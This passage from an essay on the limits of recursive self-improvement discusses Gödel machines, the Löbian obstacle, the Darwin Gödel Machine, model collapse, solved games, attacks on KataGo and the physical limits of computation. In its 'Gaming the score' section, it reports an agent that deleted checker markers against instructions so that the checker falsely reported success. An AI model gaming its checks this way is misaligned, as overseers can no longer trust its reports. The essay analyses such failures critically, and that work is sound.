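The theorem also covers only the rewrites that the machine makes. If the machine never finds a proof, it keeps its initial program, however bad, and the theorem still holds. Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality is a more demanding standard, since it compares a program with every other program that fits on the same computer. A Gödel machine reaches at most the best program it can find and justify.

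Gödel proved that any consistent list of axioms that a program could generate, and that is rich enough for arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine therefore has to ignore some real improvements, even with unlimited time. Schmidhuber isn't worried by this, because if no proof exists that a rewrite is useful, "then humans cannot do much either". But humans can act on evidence without a proof. Doctors, for example, adopt drugs that did well in trials, though nobody proves from axioms that the drugs work.

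A better reply is that the machine can use trials too. One of its instructions turns an observation into a theorem, which it could combine with the axioms of probability to prove that a rewrite is probably an improvement. It would need prior probabilities to do this, so it has the same problem as AIXI of how to choose them.

### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a further difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it builds agents like itself, which do the same in turn. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes the difficulty as one of trust. A builder trusts its successors if it can prove that everything they conclude will be true.

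Suppose a builder and its successor use the same axioms, T, and each acts only when T proves that the action is safe. The builder can't check all of the successor's future actions in advance, but it knows that the successor will act only on a proof. To conclude that those actions will be safe, the builder needs the principle "if T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe".

This looks harmless, but the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that T can establish the principle for a particular action only if T can already prove that the action is safe. Write P for "the action is safe" and □P for "T proves P", and suppose that T proves □P → P (if T proves P, then P). The argument then goes as follows:

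1. Gödel's method of self-reference gives us a sentence S that is equivalent to □S → P.
2. T can reason about its own proofs. If T proved S, it would also prove □S → P, by step 1. It would prove □S too, because it can check its own proof of S. From these it would prove P. So T proves □S → □P.
3. Combining this with the supposition, T proves □S → P.
4. By step 1, that is equivalent to S, so T proves S. It can check this proof, so it proves □S. With step 3, it proves P.

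If a set of axioms could prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if the axioms prove it, then the axioms would prove every statement, including 0 = 1. So a builder with consistent axioms can't prove in general that everything a successor proves from the same axioms is true.

The obstacle doesn't affect every rewrite of a Gödel machine. A rewrite that makes the machine press a lever forever, for example, involves no further proofs. Schmidhuber also suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. That looks harder than he suggests, because the benefit of a faster searcher comes from the rewrites it will find, and the only information available about those rewrites is that the machine's own axioms will prove them worthwhile.

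There are several ways round the obstacle, but each has a cost:

- The builder can give its successor weaker axioms. If the builder has all of T plus an axiom that whatever T proves is true, it can trust a successor that uses T alone. But each generation then loses an axiom. A builder that starts with ten such axioms stacked on top of T can approve ten generations, and the chain then ends, as chains of total endorsement do in Alexander's theorem.
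- It can check each of the successor's proofs as they arrive. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because a builder that has read a proof of P can prove P itself. The builder then has to stay at work for as long as the successor does, and the successor can't act on a proof too long for the builder to read.
- It can settle for proving that the successor follows the same rule, acting only on proofs from T and building only successors that do likewise. It may be able to show this by inspecting the code. But it never shows that the rule leads to safe actions, and no later generation may adopt better axioms.
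- It can give up certainty. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't go on to show that such agents would tile. Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility under several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations.

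Probabilistic trust is the most natural of these for real systems, since people rely on it all the time, but small doubts add up over a long sequence of successors. If each generation independently has a 99 per cent chance of being trustworthy, the chance that 100 generations in a row are all trustworthy is only about 37 per cent.

### Can an agent certify its own generality?

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar also claims that no agent can certify its own generality. He concludes that plans for recursive self-improvement are "ill-posed" if they depend on an agent verifying that it, or its successor, is generally intelligent.

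His proof uses Rice's theorem. If some programs have a given property of behaviour and others don't, then by this theorem no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property. If generality is such a property, no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether it is general.

That is much weaker than the claim that an agent can't certify itself. A builder needs a correct answer about only one successor, not a procedure that works for every agent, and it can choose a successor that is easy to judge. It can also use a procedure that sometimes returns "don't know". A Gödel machine works this way, because it stays as it is whenever it can't find a proof.

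Rice's theorem also probably doesn't apply to the agents Majumdar considers. The usual proof constructs an agent that first runs some arbitrary program and starts behaving intelligently only if that program halts. Deciding whether this agent is general would require solving the halting problem. But Majumdar's agents must stay within fixed limits on time and computation, and the constructed agent would break any such limit when the program runs for too long. If there are finitely many tasks, each of limited length, a checker could run the agent on all of them. This might take far too long to be practical, but it is possible in principle, unlike deciding the halting problem.

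Testing a sample of tasks is quicker. If an agent failed one task in a hundred, it would have only about a 5 per cent chance of passing all of 300 randomly chosen tasks. Passing them all is good evidence that the agent fails less than one task in a hundred. Majumdar is right that this evidence depends on drawing the test tasks from the same mix as the tasks the agent will face later, and a builder may not know that mix.

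Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, similarly prove that no general procedure can decide whether a rewrite is an improvement. They also propose a threshold like von Neumann's minimum number of parts. To rewrite itself completely, a system needs an adequate description of itself and the ability to simulate how it works, and they find no evidence that current language models have both. The threshold may matter less in practice than in their theory, because a model that knows little about its own workings can still edit files and run tests.

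### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites its own code but replaces proofs with tests. The system improves coding agents, each consisting of a language model and a scaffold (the code, prompts and tools through which the model acts). A new tool may help one model and hinder another, and nobody knows how to prove in advance which will happen.

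The system works as follows:

1. It starts an archive with a single agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files.
2. It picks a parent from the archive. An agent is more likely to be picked if it scores well and less likely if it already has many working offspring, but every agent always has some chance.
3. A language model reads the logs of the parent's test results and proposes a new feature. The parent then writes this feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
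4. The new agent takes a coding test. It starts with ten tasks, and gets more only if it does well enough.
5. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The researchers repeated this cycle 80 times, which took about two weeks for one of the two tests. The model's weights, its trained numbers, did not change, so all the improvement came from the scaffold. For example, the first agent could only view or replace whole files, while later agents could view particular lines and replace particular strings. Some later agents also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best.

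On SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects, the first agent solved 20.0 per cent of the tasks and the best agent solved 50.0 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks used in the search. Zhang, Hu and colleagues then tested both agents on all of Polyglot, where the first scored 14.2 per cent and the best 30.7 per cent.

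The figure for the full benchmark is more trustworthy. Almost a third of the apparent gain on Polyglot disappeared when the researchers added tasks not used in the selection. The first agent scored about the same on both sets, so the search had probably picked an agent that happened to suit the 50 tasks, rather than those tasks just being easier. The SWE-bench result may be somewhat too high for the same reason.

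#### What the controls show

The researchers also ran versions of the system with parts removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always modifies the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

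The version in which the first agent makes all the changes is the most relevant to Good's argument, because its builder never improves. It gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. So nearly two thirds of the gain didn't depend on recursive self-improvement, and letting the improved agents do the building added the other 11 points. With so few tasks and such slow runs, chance could have made this difference several points larger or smaller.

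There is some more direct evidence that the agents became better builders. In the full system, 51 per cent of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the first agent made all the changes.

The archive mattered about as much. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, so a builder that accepted only improvements would not have reached it by this route. Keeping inferior designs is a practical way to escape some of the dead ends that Chalmers discussed.

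The improvements also worked with some other models. When the researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the SWE-bench agents, the first agent scored 19.0 per cent and the best one 59.5. But the best Polyglot agent, which the system had tested with OpenAI's o3-mini, raised the score only from 32.0 to 33.3 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 35.6 to 36.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang, Hu and colleagues count this as evidence that the gains generalise, but differences of just over one point could easily be due to chance.

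#### Gaming the score

A system that selects agents by score will also select agents that get the score dishonestly. Sakana AI, a company that took part in the research, described a side experiment in which the team tried to stop agents from claiming to have used tools when they hadn't. The team wrote a checker that looked for special markers in the agents' logs. One agent removed the markers, against explicit instructions, and the checker then reported success. The researchers could trace the change because the archive records each agent's code. They report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents they generated.

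An agent that did this would count as an improvement by the system's standard of optimality. A Gödel machine could make the same mistake if its utility function referred to the checker's output instead of the agent's honesty, and it would have proved that the change was worthwhile.

### Later systems of the same kind

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that agents that are better at coding are also better at building improved agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, one of several successors surveyed in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), drops this assumption and rates an agent by its *clade*, a biologists' term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose one agent solves 45 per cent of its tasks but its descendants average 30 per cent, while another solves 35 per cent and its descendants average 48 per cent. The second is probably the better parent, even though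 the first is the better coder. However, the system has to build and test some of an agent's descendants before it can estimate how well they will perform overall.

Live-SWE-Agent changes its scaffold while working on a task, mainly by writing new tools for itself. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe, improves its evaluators as well as its agents, in stages so that the standard doesn't shift too quickly. Changing the evaluators could help when agents have learned to exploit a fixed test, but it makes progress harder to measure. If an agent scores 60 on one test and its successor scores 70 on another, we can't tell from the scores which is better.

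Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conclude that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own ability to improve, and that even the most sophisticated ones rely on external benchmarks and criteria that people designed. Control experiments with the Darwin Gödel Machine suggest a modest gain in its ability to improve itself, but its developers set the model, the tests and the rules for choosing parent agents, and the agents couldn't change them.

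### How far a frozen model can go

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, ask how much a system can improve if its weights never change. They compare the model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to his workshop. Better tools let him make more things but don't make his hands more skilful. They argue that rewriting the scaffold may likewise extend what a system can do, up to a limit set by the weights.

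Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, and a system starts at 0.4 with a ceiling of 0.9. Its future gains can total at most 0.5, so at most ten rounds of revision can each add 0.05 or more. If the system keeps revising itself forever, its gains must shrink towards zero.

The result depends on two assumptions, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues say that neither is a theorem. The first is that a new scaffold can extend what the system can reach without any change to the weights. The second is that the weights set a maximum quality the model can reach with any scaffold it can build.

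No system can score above 1 on a scale that ends there, so the gains of a system that retrains its weights must shrink too. Frozen weights make a difference only if their ceiling is well below 1, and that depends on what counts as a scaffold. An agent that can write any Python program could write one that trains a new neural network, then use that network as a tool. The agent's own weights would be unchanged, but the new network might be far more capable. If this counts as rewriting the scaffold, the ceiling includes everything the model could eventually build, which is Bostrom's indirect reach, and nobody knows how high that is. The ceiling is a more useful idea if "scaffold" means only prompts, ordinary tools and ways of dividing up a task, though it doesn't apply to a laboratory that trains new models.

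The Darwin Gödel Machine's score more than doubled with frozen weights, but this doesn't prove that a new scaffold lets a model solve tasks it couldn't solve before. One of the improvements was to make several attempts and choose the best. The first agent might have solved many of the same tasks if it had been allowed as many attempts. In that case, the new scaffold only made the model more reliable at tasks it could already solve.

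Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose, but have not run, an experiment that would separate these possibilities. Researchers would keep the model fixed and give it increasingly capable scaffolds, starting with no tools, then adding the ability to run tests, to search code, and finally to write and keep its own tools. For each scaffold, they would count the tasks the model solves in at least one of many attempts. If this number doesn't rise, new scaffolds aren't expanding the range of tasks the model can solve.

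In one experiment, two Claude models revised their own work for up to four rounds on each of 55 SWE-bench tasks. The stronger model's average gain was 0.156 in the second round, 0.068 in the third and 0.029 in the fourth. The weaker model's gains were 0.097, 0.036 and 0.033. A ceiling on improvement would produce this pattern, but the gains would probably have shrunk without one, because tasks already solved count as zero gain in later rounds and the tasks still unsolved tend to be the hard ones.

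They also studied 401 sessions of real programming with AI and found that the amount of code changed tended to fall over a session. The same was true of 9,395 sessions by human programmers before AI tools existed. People usually make big changes first and polish later, so this pattern isn't evidence that frozen weights are holding the AI systems back.

The choice of model made a large difference. With scaffolds of the same kind, the weaker model solved 29 to 38 per cent of tasks and the stronger one 71 to 75 per cent, counting a task as solved only if every test passed. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also cite work by Xue and Yang, who let a model design its own improvement process while it ran. This beat human-designed procedures when the model was strong, but did worse than them when it was medium. This is some evidence that the value of a flexible scaffold depends on the model inside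 it, so scaffolds alone are unlikely to improve a weak model very much.

Running many copies can also get more from a frozen model, but only if the copies make different mistakes. On 23 of the 55 tasks, more than half of a pool of 30 workers built from the two Claude models failed, so a majority vote would have failed too. Models from different companies might share fewer mistakes, but Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues didn't test any.

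### Training on its own output

A builder that can change its weights might try to improve by training on its own writing. If it writes a large amount of text and trains a successor to imitate it, the best possible imitator is an exact copy of the builder, so perfect training would bring no improvement.

Imperfect training makes the problem worse. If a model uses a word once in every thousand words on average, a 1,000-word sample of its writing has about a 37 per cent chance of not containing that word. A successor trained on a sample without the word may never use it, and later generations then can't learn it from earlier ones. Rare facts and unusual styles can disappear in the same way. Researchers call this degeneration *model collapse*.

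*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) treats each round of training as a weighted average:

next target = α × outside source + (1 − α) × the model's own output

If α stays at 0.1, each generation removes a tenth of the remaining difference between the model and the outside source, so less than 10 per cent of the original difference is left after 22 generations. If α is zero, nothing corrects the model's errors.

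Ordinary tests may not reveal the problem in time. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) describes experiments in which models trained repeatedly on their own output. At first they did well on standard measures, though their predictions were already becoming less varied. Later they deteriorated badly in every run. Models stayed stable when the researchers reduced the share of self-generated text as variety fell. A builder that tests only average performance could therefore approve several generations of successors before noticing a problem.

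A model can improve without new data from outside. Suppose a model writes 100 attempted proofs, a proof-checking program accepts five, and the model trains on those five. The model wrote all of its own training data, yet after training it may well write better proofs. A Gödel machine can likewise improve itself just by working out the consequences of its axioms.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors* allows for this by counting experiments, formal verification and independent performance criteria as sources of correction, even though none of them has to supply a share of the training data. Something other than the model's current output must be able to show that the output is wrong. This version of the claim is very plausible but hard to refute, because whatever makes a successor better will count as a source of correction.

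How good the correction has to be is a more open question. Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed 1,250 papers for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) and found that self-improvement works best where the evaluator is most reliable. They rank formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, highest and models that judge their own work without help lowest. According to *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), systems that run on their own often have no reliable signal for choosing their training data. Chen and colleagues add that no practical system needs to cut itself off completely from outside correction, but nobody knows how little is enough.

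They also distinguish checking an answer from deciding which questions are worth answering, and their ranking of evaluators covers only the checking. A model that trains against a proof checker can keep improving at proving the theorems it attempts, but the checker does not steer it toward important theorems over trivial ones.

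## Perfect chess and Go, and what physics allows a computer to do

The rules of a board game define success, so a builder doesn't have to decide which questions are worth answering. In checkers, chess and Go, both players see the whole board and nothing depends on luck, so each position has an exact value, which is the result if neither side makes a mistake from then on. A perfect player always gets at least this result, however intelligent its opponent is.

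You can find these values by starting from the end of the game. Suppose two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. With one or two stones left, the player to move wins at once. With three left, the player to move loses, because either choice leaves the opponent with one or two. With four or five, the player to move can win by leaving three. The pattern continues, so the player to move loses whenever the number of stones is a multiple of three. Game theorists call this reasoning *minimax*, because each player picks the move that leaves the opponent's best reply as weak as possible.

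Hutter notes that minimax puts an upper bound on skill at chess, as it does at tic-tac-toe. To reach that bound, a program would have to search every line of play to the end of the game. He considers this infeasible in our universe, so chess programs can only keep getting closer to the bound. He adds in an aside that there might be enough matter in the universe to build an optimal chess player, but probably not an optimal Go player.

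### Solving checkers

People have reached the bound in checkers. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, announced that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. They started in 1989 and at one point used more than 200 processors.

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, too many for the researchers to store, so they worked from both ends of the game:

1. Working backwards from the end, they found the value of every position with ten or fewer pieces. There are 39 trillion of these.
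2. Working forwards from the opening, they followed lines of play until they reached a position whose value they already knew. This happens fairly soon, because the rules force players to capture pieces.

The forward search can skip most positions. To prove that you can hold a draw, you have to consider every move your opponent might make, but only one good reply to each. If there are eight possible moves at each turn, a full search ten turns ahead covers about a billion lines of play. In the best case, skipping reduces this to about 33,000. The researchers needed to solve only 19 of the roughly 300 three-move openings.

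They estimate that the forward search took about 10¹⁴ steps, because the stored proof has about 10⁷ positions and evaluating each one took a search of about 10⁷ more. The total is a rough measure of effort, not a count of different positions, but it is only one step for every five million positions in the game.

Checkers is *weakly solved*, meaning a program can get the perfect result from the start of the game. A *strong* solution would give the value of every position that can arise. The researchers think one is unlikely soon, because even a well-compressed table of those values would need about 10¹⁸ bytes.

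*Solving the Game of Checkers* (Schaeffer and Lake, 1996) distinguishes three senses in which a program can "solve" a game. Arthur Samuel's program solved checkers in the public's mind when it beat a self-proclaimed master in 1962. Schaeffer's program Chinook solved it in practice by becoming the best player in the world, and by 1996 it was much stronger than any human. Solving it for certain required a proof that a program could play without ever losing, which took another 11 years.

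The best humans were already close to perfect at checkers. Marion Tinsley, whom Schaeffer and colleagues call the greatest player who ever lived, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. The best human may be much further from perfect in a game with more room for mistakes.

### Learning by self-play

In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. It had learned partly from human games. A later DeepMind program, AlphaZero, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone and beat the leading programs in all three.

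AlphaZero learns by playing against itself:

1. A neural network looks at a position, suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning.
2. A search follows the most promising moves further ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its suggestions match the moves the search preferred, and its estimates match who actually won.
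4. The improved network guides the next search, which produces better games to learn from.

AlphaZero plays far better than any of its programmers, because the results of games determined its strategy, as in Ashby's mechanical chess player. Self-play is a limited form of recursive self-improvement, since each version helps train the next. But people designed the training procedure, and it doesn't change.

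### Beating KataGo

KataGo, an open-source Go program by the computer scientist David Wu, uses an improved version of AlphaZero's method and is far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker program solely to beat it. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. Training the attacker took less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

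The attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo set to play well above human level, and still won 72 per cent when KataGo examined ten million positions before every move.

Most amateurs could beat it, but it beats KataGo by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo fails to recognise the danger in time. Human experts learned this method and used it to beat KataGo without help from a computer.

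The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker. As in rock-paper-scissors, none of these players beats all the others, so a single ranking of players by strength can be misleading.

The results also set a minimum on how far KataGo is from perfect play. Under rules that don't allow draws, one colour can win every game by playing perfectly. A perfect player that takes each colour equally often therefore wins at least half its games against anyone. KataGo won only 28 per cent against this attacker, so on this measure it is at least 22 percentage points short of perfect. Game theorists call the full shortfall a player's *exploitability*, which is how much better the best possible opponent does against that player than against a perfect one. Nobody can compute this exactly for Go, and a better attacker might reveal a larger shortfall.

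You might expect KataGo's developers to fix a weakness that amateurs can understand. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to do so:

- KataGo's developer had added examples of the attack to its training. The resulting program reliably beat the original attacker, but a newly trained one won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.
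- The researchers put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then learned to defend against it. The final attacker still won 42 per cent of its games at the same setting.
- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a design that processes images differently. It lost to the ring attack too.

The first two defences made KataGo harder to beat, particularly when it searched deeply. But most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring, and KataGo didn't generalise from the variations it had seen in training.

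Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the problem. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never reach the positions that would expose its mistakes. The same could happen to a builder that tests each successor in matches against the previous one. Its successors could improve for many generations and still share a mistake that no test reveals, because all of them make it.

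### Playing perfectly and winning most often

Perfect play isn't always the best way to beat an opponent who makes mistakes. Suppose a chess program is in a drawn position and has three possible moves. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0.

| Move | Against a perfect opponent | Against this opponent | Average score against this opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplify the game | Draw | Always a draw | 0.50 |
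| Set a safe trap | Draw | Wins 30 per cent of the time, otherwise draws | 0.65 |
| Take a wild risk | Loss | Wins 90 per cent of the time, otherwise loses | 0.90 |

Minimax treats the first two moves as equally good and rejects the third. Someone who knows how this opponent plays would take the risk. Similarly, the checkers proof guarantees at least a draw but doesn't necessarily show how to win if the opponent makes a losing mistake.

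In July 2026 the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one, starting each game with a two-stone advantage worth about 18.5 points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) quotes him as saying that the program's weakness "seems to be that it is too perfect", because it doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind.

KataGo isn't perfect, as the ring attack shows, but Shin may be right about the risks. A program trained by self-play normally chooses moves as if its opponent will play much as it does, so it is unlikely to try a bad move that works only if a human misses the reply. Even so, KataGo came from behind in the first game after Shin made a mistake.

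The match doesn't measure the gap between humans and machines very precisely. Some analysts had thought a human might need six stones, so Shin's result suggests the gap is smaller than they believed. But he played only three games, and KataGo had 20 seconds per move and wasn't allowed to calculate during Shin's turns, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that before the match, Shin said it was currently impossible to beat AI without a handicap.

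Anyone who claims that a program is the best possible Go player therefore needs to specify the opponents. The best program against perfect players, the best against professionals and the best against KataGo could be three different programs.

### The cost of a bit and the speed of a kilogram

In all these games a perfect strategy exists, and whether anyone can build a computer that follows it depends partly on physics.

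One limit concerns *erasure*. A computer erases a bit when it overwrites a 0 or a 1 without keeping any record of which it was. Rolf Landauer showed that this releases at least

k_B × T × ln 2

joules of heat, where T is the temperature in kelvins and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a single joule is enough to erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. The reason is that the laws of physics never turn two different states of a closed system into the same state. If the computer no longer holds the difference between 0 and 1, that difference must have gone somewhere else, such as into the random motion of molecules, which we experience as heat.

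The physicist Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that von Neumann wrongly guessed that every logical operation must dissipate at least this much energy. Turning a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0 loses no information, so in principle it needn't release any heat. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could do any calculation entirely in reversible steps of this kind. Landauer's limit therefore applies to erasing information, and it limits computing only for machines that erase as they go, as ordinary computers do.

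A second limit comes from quantum mechanics. In the 1960s Hans Bremermann argued that a kilogram of matter can process at most roughly 10⁵⁰ bits per second. Lloyd reports that critics said Bremermann had misinterpreted the uncertainty principle, but a later theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin leads to a similar number. Under this theorem, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is a very small constant of nature. More energy therefore allows faster operations.

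Lloyd applies the theorem to an imaginary "ultimate laptop" that weighs one kilogram, fills one litre and uses all the energy in its mass for computing. It would perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second and store about 2 × 10³¹ bits. Using all of that memory would require turning the laptop's matter into radiation at about 600 million degrees. Lloyd says the result would look like a thermonuclear explosion, and he doesn't claim that anyone could build or control it.

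The speed of light limits how quickly different parts of the laptop can exchange results. A signal takes about a third of a nanosecond to cross the machine, and in that time each bit can change about ten billion times. The laptop therefore suits tasks that split into many independent parts. If every step depends on a result from the other side of the machine, most of the laptop will be idle most of the time.

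Getting rid of heat is an even harder problem. Any real machine makes errors, and correcting them means erasing information, which produces heat. Lloyd calculates that the laptop would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations. Even then it would have to shed heat at about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off.

Lloyd also considers a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores about one bit per atom. It could perform around 10⁴⁰ operations per second, but almost all of them would have to be reversible, because if each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off more than a hundred times as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun.

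### Chess, Go and 227 choices

Suppose someone wants to use the ultimate laptop to play perfect chess. Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of chess positions between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰, and a common estimate is about 5 × 10⁴⁴. The laptop could visit each of these positions a million times in one second, but it couldn't store the results. Recording whether each position is a win, a draw or a loss would take about 8 × 10⁴⁴ bits, roughly 40 trillion times what the laptop can hold.

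The checkers researchers used compression to fit an average of 154 positions into each byte. At that rate, a chess table would still need more than a trillion ultimate laptops. But Hutter's aside about chess looks right, because the compressed table would need less than a millionth of the Earth's mass if ordinary matter can store one bit per atom.

A proof might not need a table. The checkers proof took one step for every five million positions, and the same ratio in chess would leave about 10³⁸ steps. But the saving may grow with the size of the game. In checkers, the exponent fell by about a third, from nearly 21 for the number of positions to 14 for the number of steps. A similar fall in chess would leave about 10³⁰ steps, few enough for the laptop to store a result for each. Nobody knows how short a proof for chess could be, and checkers alone is far too little evidence to tell which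 of these patterns to expect, if either.

Go has far more positions than chess. A board has 361 points, each of which can be empty, black or white, so there are about 1.7 × 10¹⁷² possible arrangements, of which about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ are legal. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. If every atom stored the value of one legal position, the table would cover about one position in 10⁹⁰. Even a proof that needed only the square root of the number of legal positions would involve more positions than there are atoms.

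The laptop's speed also doesn't help much when a problem has no structure to exploit. Suppose a problem is a series of yes-or-no choices with one correct combination, and the only way to find it is to try them all. Each extra choice doubles the number of combinations. If the laptop had been running since the Big Bang, about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds ago, and tried one combination per operation, it would have tried about 2 × 10⁶⁸ by now. That is enough for 227 choices, and a million such laptops could have handled only 247.

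A 227-bit program is about as long as 28 characters of text. Even the ultimate laptop couldn't find the best program for Russell and Subramanian's 8-megabyte computer by trying them all, because a program that fills that memory is about 67 million bits long.

### Larger boards

Trying everything is hopeless with numbers this large, but a large number of positions doesn't by itself make a game hard, because there could be a shortcut. In the game with the pile of stones, dividing by three works for a pile of any size, even one with 10¹⁷⁰ stones.

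Mathematicians have shown that some games have no general shortcut of this kind. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved this for a version of chess on an n-by-n board, with more pieces as the board grows. Any program that correctly finds the value of every position needs, in the worst case, a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of n, such as n² or n¹⁰. J. M. Robson soon proved the same for checkers and for Go under one common set of rules. These theorems apply to all possible programs, including any written by a builder far more intelligent than we are.

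The theorems imply much less about the boards people play on. An ordinary chessboard has a fixed number of positions, so one enormous but finite table could contain the answer to every question about it. The theorems describe how the work grows as the board gets larger, and set no minimum on the work required for the 8-by-8 board. Checkers is hard in the same sense, yet Schaeffer and colleagues solved it on the standard board.

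The theorems also concern the hardest positions, and the opening position may be easier. Hex is an extreme example, because a short proof shows that the first player can win from an empty board of any size. Two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect their own two sides of the board. Draws are impossible, and an extra stone never hurts the player who has it. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if playing second. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the first player must have a winning strategy. Nobody knows what that strategy is on large boards, just as nobody knows the best program for Russell and Subramanian's chess computer.

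Yampolskiy argues that some kinds of problems will only ever be solvable approximately, and that better approximations will come from more hardware, not higher intelligence. The history of Go programs doesn't fit the second claim. Wang and colleagues credit better design and training with making KataGo several orders of magnitude more efficient than ELF OpenGo, an earlier superhuman program. Even when no program can solve a problem exactly in a reasonable time, one program may get much closer than another on the same machine.

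### Brains, chips and Landauer's limit

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Hutter cites estimates that it does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per second, based on counts of neurons and synapses, simulations of small pieces of brain, and comparisons with speech-recognition programs. These figures are rough because neurons don't do arithmetic the way a chip does.

The comparison with chips uses figures from *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a short note by the research organisation Forethought. It estimates that the best chips of the time performed about 10¹³ operations per joule. It also assumes that one low-precision operation on a conventional chip erases about ten bits, which converts Landauer's limit on the energy needed to erase a bit into a limit on operations per joule.

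| | Operations per joule | Operations per second on 20 watts |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Human brain | 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| Landauer's limit | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 6 × 10²⁰ |

On these figures, the brain is 5 to 50 times as efficient as the chip, but the limit is at least 60,000 times the brain's efficiency. Reversible computers could in principle exceed that limit.

Besides its energy use per operation, the brain is limited by having to fit inside a skull and run on food. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts has five million times as much power as a brain, even if it uses that power less efficiently. Physics therefore gives no reason to think that the largest possible computer is anywhere near the size of a human brain.

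### Forethought's estimate

Forethought's main question is how far AI could improve before it runs into physical limits. It measures progress in *effective compute*, which treats better software as if it were extra computing power. If a new training method gets the same result with a tenth of the computing, for example, effective compute has gone up tenfold. The estimates are:

| Source of improvement | Possible increase |
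|---|---|
| Better software | 10¹² |
| More efficient chips | 10⁶ |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | 10⁵ |
| More chips, using all the Sun's energy | a further 10⁹ |

Together these come to a factor of 10²³ with energy captured on Earth, or 10³² with all the energy from the Sun.

The estimate for more efficient chips is the gap between today's chips and Landauer's limit, rounded down. Forethought cites an estimate by the research group Epoch that current chip technology could improve only about 200-fold, so most of this factor depends on technology that doesn't exist. To estimate the gain from more chips, Forethought assumes that AI's share of the world's electricity grows a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth increases the total energy supply about 3,000-fold.

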